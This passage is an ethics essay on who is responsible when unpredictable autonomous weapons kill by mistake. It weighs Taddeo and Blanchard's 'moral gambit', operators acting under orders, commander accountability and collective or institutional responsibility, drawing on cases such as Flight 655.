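Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who work on the ethics of defence technology, propose that people accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. They think moral responsibility for a weapon is meaningful only if it is justified, fair, and accepted by the person held responsible as a judgment of their own character. It is justified if the person intended and caused the outcome, and fair if they had enough information to consider the alternatives. Unpredictable weapons make these conditions hard to meet, because a system can work exactly as designed and still do something that nobody intended or could have foreseen.

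Taddeo and Blanchard's solution is a "moral gambit". People who design, develop or deploy such a weapon do everything they can to limit the danger and recognise that some of its behaviour will remain unpredictable. They then go ahead, hoping that nothing bad happens but accepting responsibility in advance for whatever follows. Nobody may order a person to make the gambit, and it can't come automatically with a rank or a job. Taddeo and Blanchard also want armed forces to buy systems that people can interpret, pass technical information promptly to those deciding whether to use them, and set up procedures for audit and redress.

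They permit the gambit only for non-lethal weapons, because with lethal ones it would gamble with other people's lives. But they classify weapons by purpose, so a weapon meant only to destroy equipment counts as non-lethal. An air-defence system used only against missiles would therefore qualify, even though it could kill a pilot if an aircraft were mislabelled as a missile. They do require the risk of unintended deaths to be as low as possible, but anyone who switches on such a system near friendly aircraft is still gambling with the crews' lives, whatever its purpose.

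A deeper problem with using the gambit to establish blame is that agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone deserve it. If it did, innocent people could become guilty by volunteering. Suppose a commander studies the risks, rightly concludes that a system will save lives, and accepts responsibility, and then a pilot dies in a way nobody could have foreseen. The commander has promised to answer for the death and perhaps to make amends. But the decision was just as good as if the pilot had lived, so the death is no reason to think worse of the commander's character.

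### Acceptance under orders or without the facts

Operators who accepted the job may still fairly face some penalties. Shoemaker recounts a case of Watson's in which you take a job keeping order at a dance hall and then cannot control an unruly crowd. The hall can fairly sack you, because you could have avoided the penalty by turning down the job. The case counts against operators who think that a lack of control rules out every sanction.

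Taddeo and Blanchard's gambit applies poorly to an operator who took her post under orders. If refusing the console would have meant a court martial, she had no fair chance to decline, and her signature on a form shows only that she obeyed. Volunteering for the Navy five years earlier isn't enough, since she didn't know then which weapon she would operate. Her acceptance counts for more if she could have asked for another post without harming her career. Even then, it might justify removing her from the job, but not calling her careless. Their own rule against ordering people to make the gambit would exclude many operators.

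An operator also can't accept a risk that others have hidden from her. If her superiors tell her the system is 99% accurate when a third of the objects it labels as missiles are not missiles, she has agreed to a much smaller risk than the one she is taking.

Since the gambit is about unpredictable behaviour, nobody can demand a complete list of what might go wrong. An informed operator might reasonably accept that the weapon could fail in ways nobody has discovered, but that doesn't commit her to answering for a fault the manufacturer had found and kept secret.

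### Someone for the victims to hold accountable

A dead pilot's family may find all this too lenient. They would get an explanation, and perhaps a sincere letter, from an operator who did nothing blameworthy, but they would have nobody to hold accountable. Robert Sparrow, who argues that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, thinks the least we owe even our enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for their deaths.

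Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, replies that killing in war is a collective act for which soldiers and commanders have always shared responsibility. His main example is Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a 14-year-old girl and killed her parents and sister. Green had already told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman argues that the leaders who kept him on duty would have been negligent even if he had never killed the family, so their blame doesn't depend on his. By the same reasoning, clearing an operator doesn't clear her commander. Schieman also points out that the law can hold commanders responsible for crimes they should have known about, a standard associated with the trial of the Japanese general Yamashita after the Second World War. (A mistaken shootdown usually isn't a crime,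 so this is only an analogy.)

Sparrow worries that it is unfair to blame commanders for what a machine chose to do. Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness", which is too quick, because the same reply would allow us to blame the operator. His better argument is that commanders are uniquely able to set the conditions for killing. The US Navy's Captor mine launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine, but people decided where to lay it and whether they were at war. But if commanders had this much control, it is fair to blame them for using it badly. Schieman's argument doesn't justify blaming anyone when the commander took every reasonable precaution.

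Suppose the designer disclosed the error rate, the commander had good reasons for the mode, and the operator had no time to check. Miller's account of collective responsibility still allows them to share responsibility for the death. He describes an analyst who identifies a man laying a bomb and a drone operator who fires on the basis of that identification. Each acts only because the other will do their part, and they share an aim, so each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the other, for the result. Miller says that being responsible isn't the same as being blameworthy or liable. An air-defence crew could therefore share responsibility for a wrongful killing, and the victim's family could question several people about it, even though nobody was at fault.

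It is often better to hold the institution accountable. Christian List and Philip Pettit think a group can be responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can understand and get evidence about its options, and has the control to choose between them. A navy may meet these requirements even when none of its members does, for instance if one office counts false labels, another chooses firing modes and a third plans the flights home. Taddeo and Blanchard object that this spreads responsibility to members who never shared the group's intentions. That is a good reason not to reproach every sailor, but a weaker reason not to make the navy apologise, pay compensation and change how it works. The United States eventually compensated the families of people killed on Flight 655, although its own inquiry had found no culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy.

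Compensation from a government may feel impersonal. Miller suggests that institutions can close gaps by designing roles that give particular people new responsibilities. Before deploying a weapon, an armed force could name an officer who would have to meet the families of anyone it killed by mistake, disclose what went wrong and order changes. The officer wouldn't take the blame for the death, but they would have the time and authority to do this job, so the families could fairly blame them for hiding the findings or leaving the fault in place.
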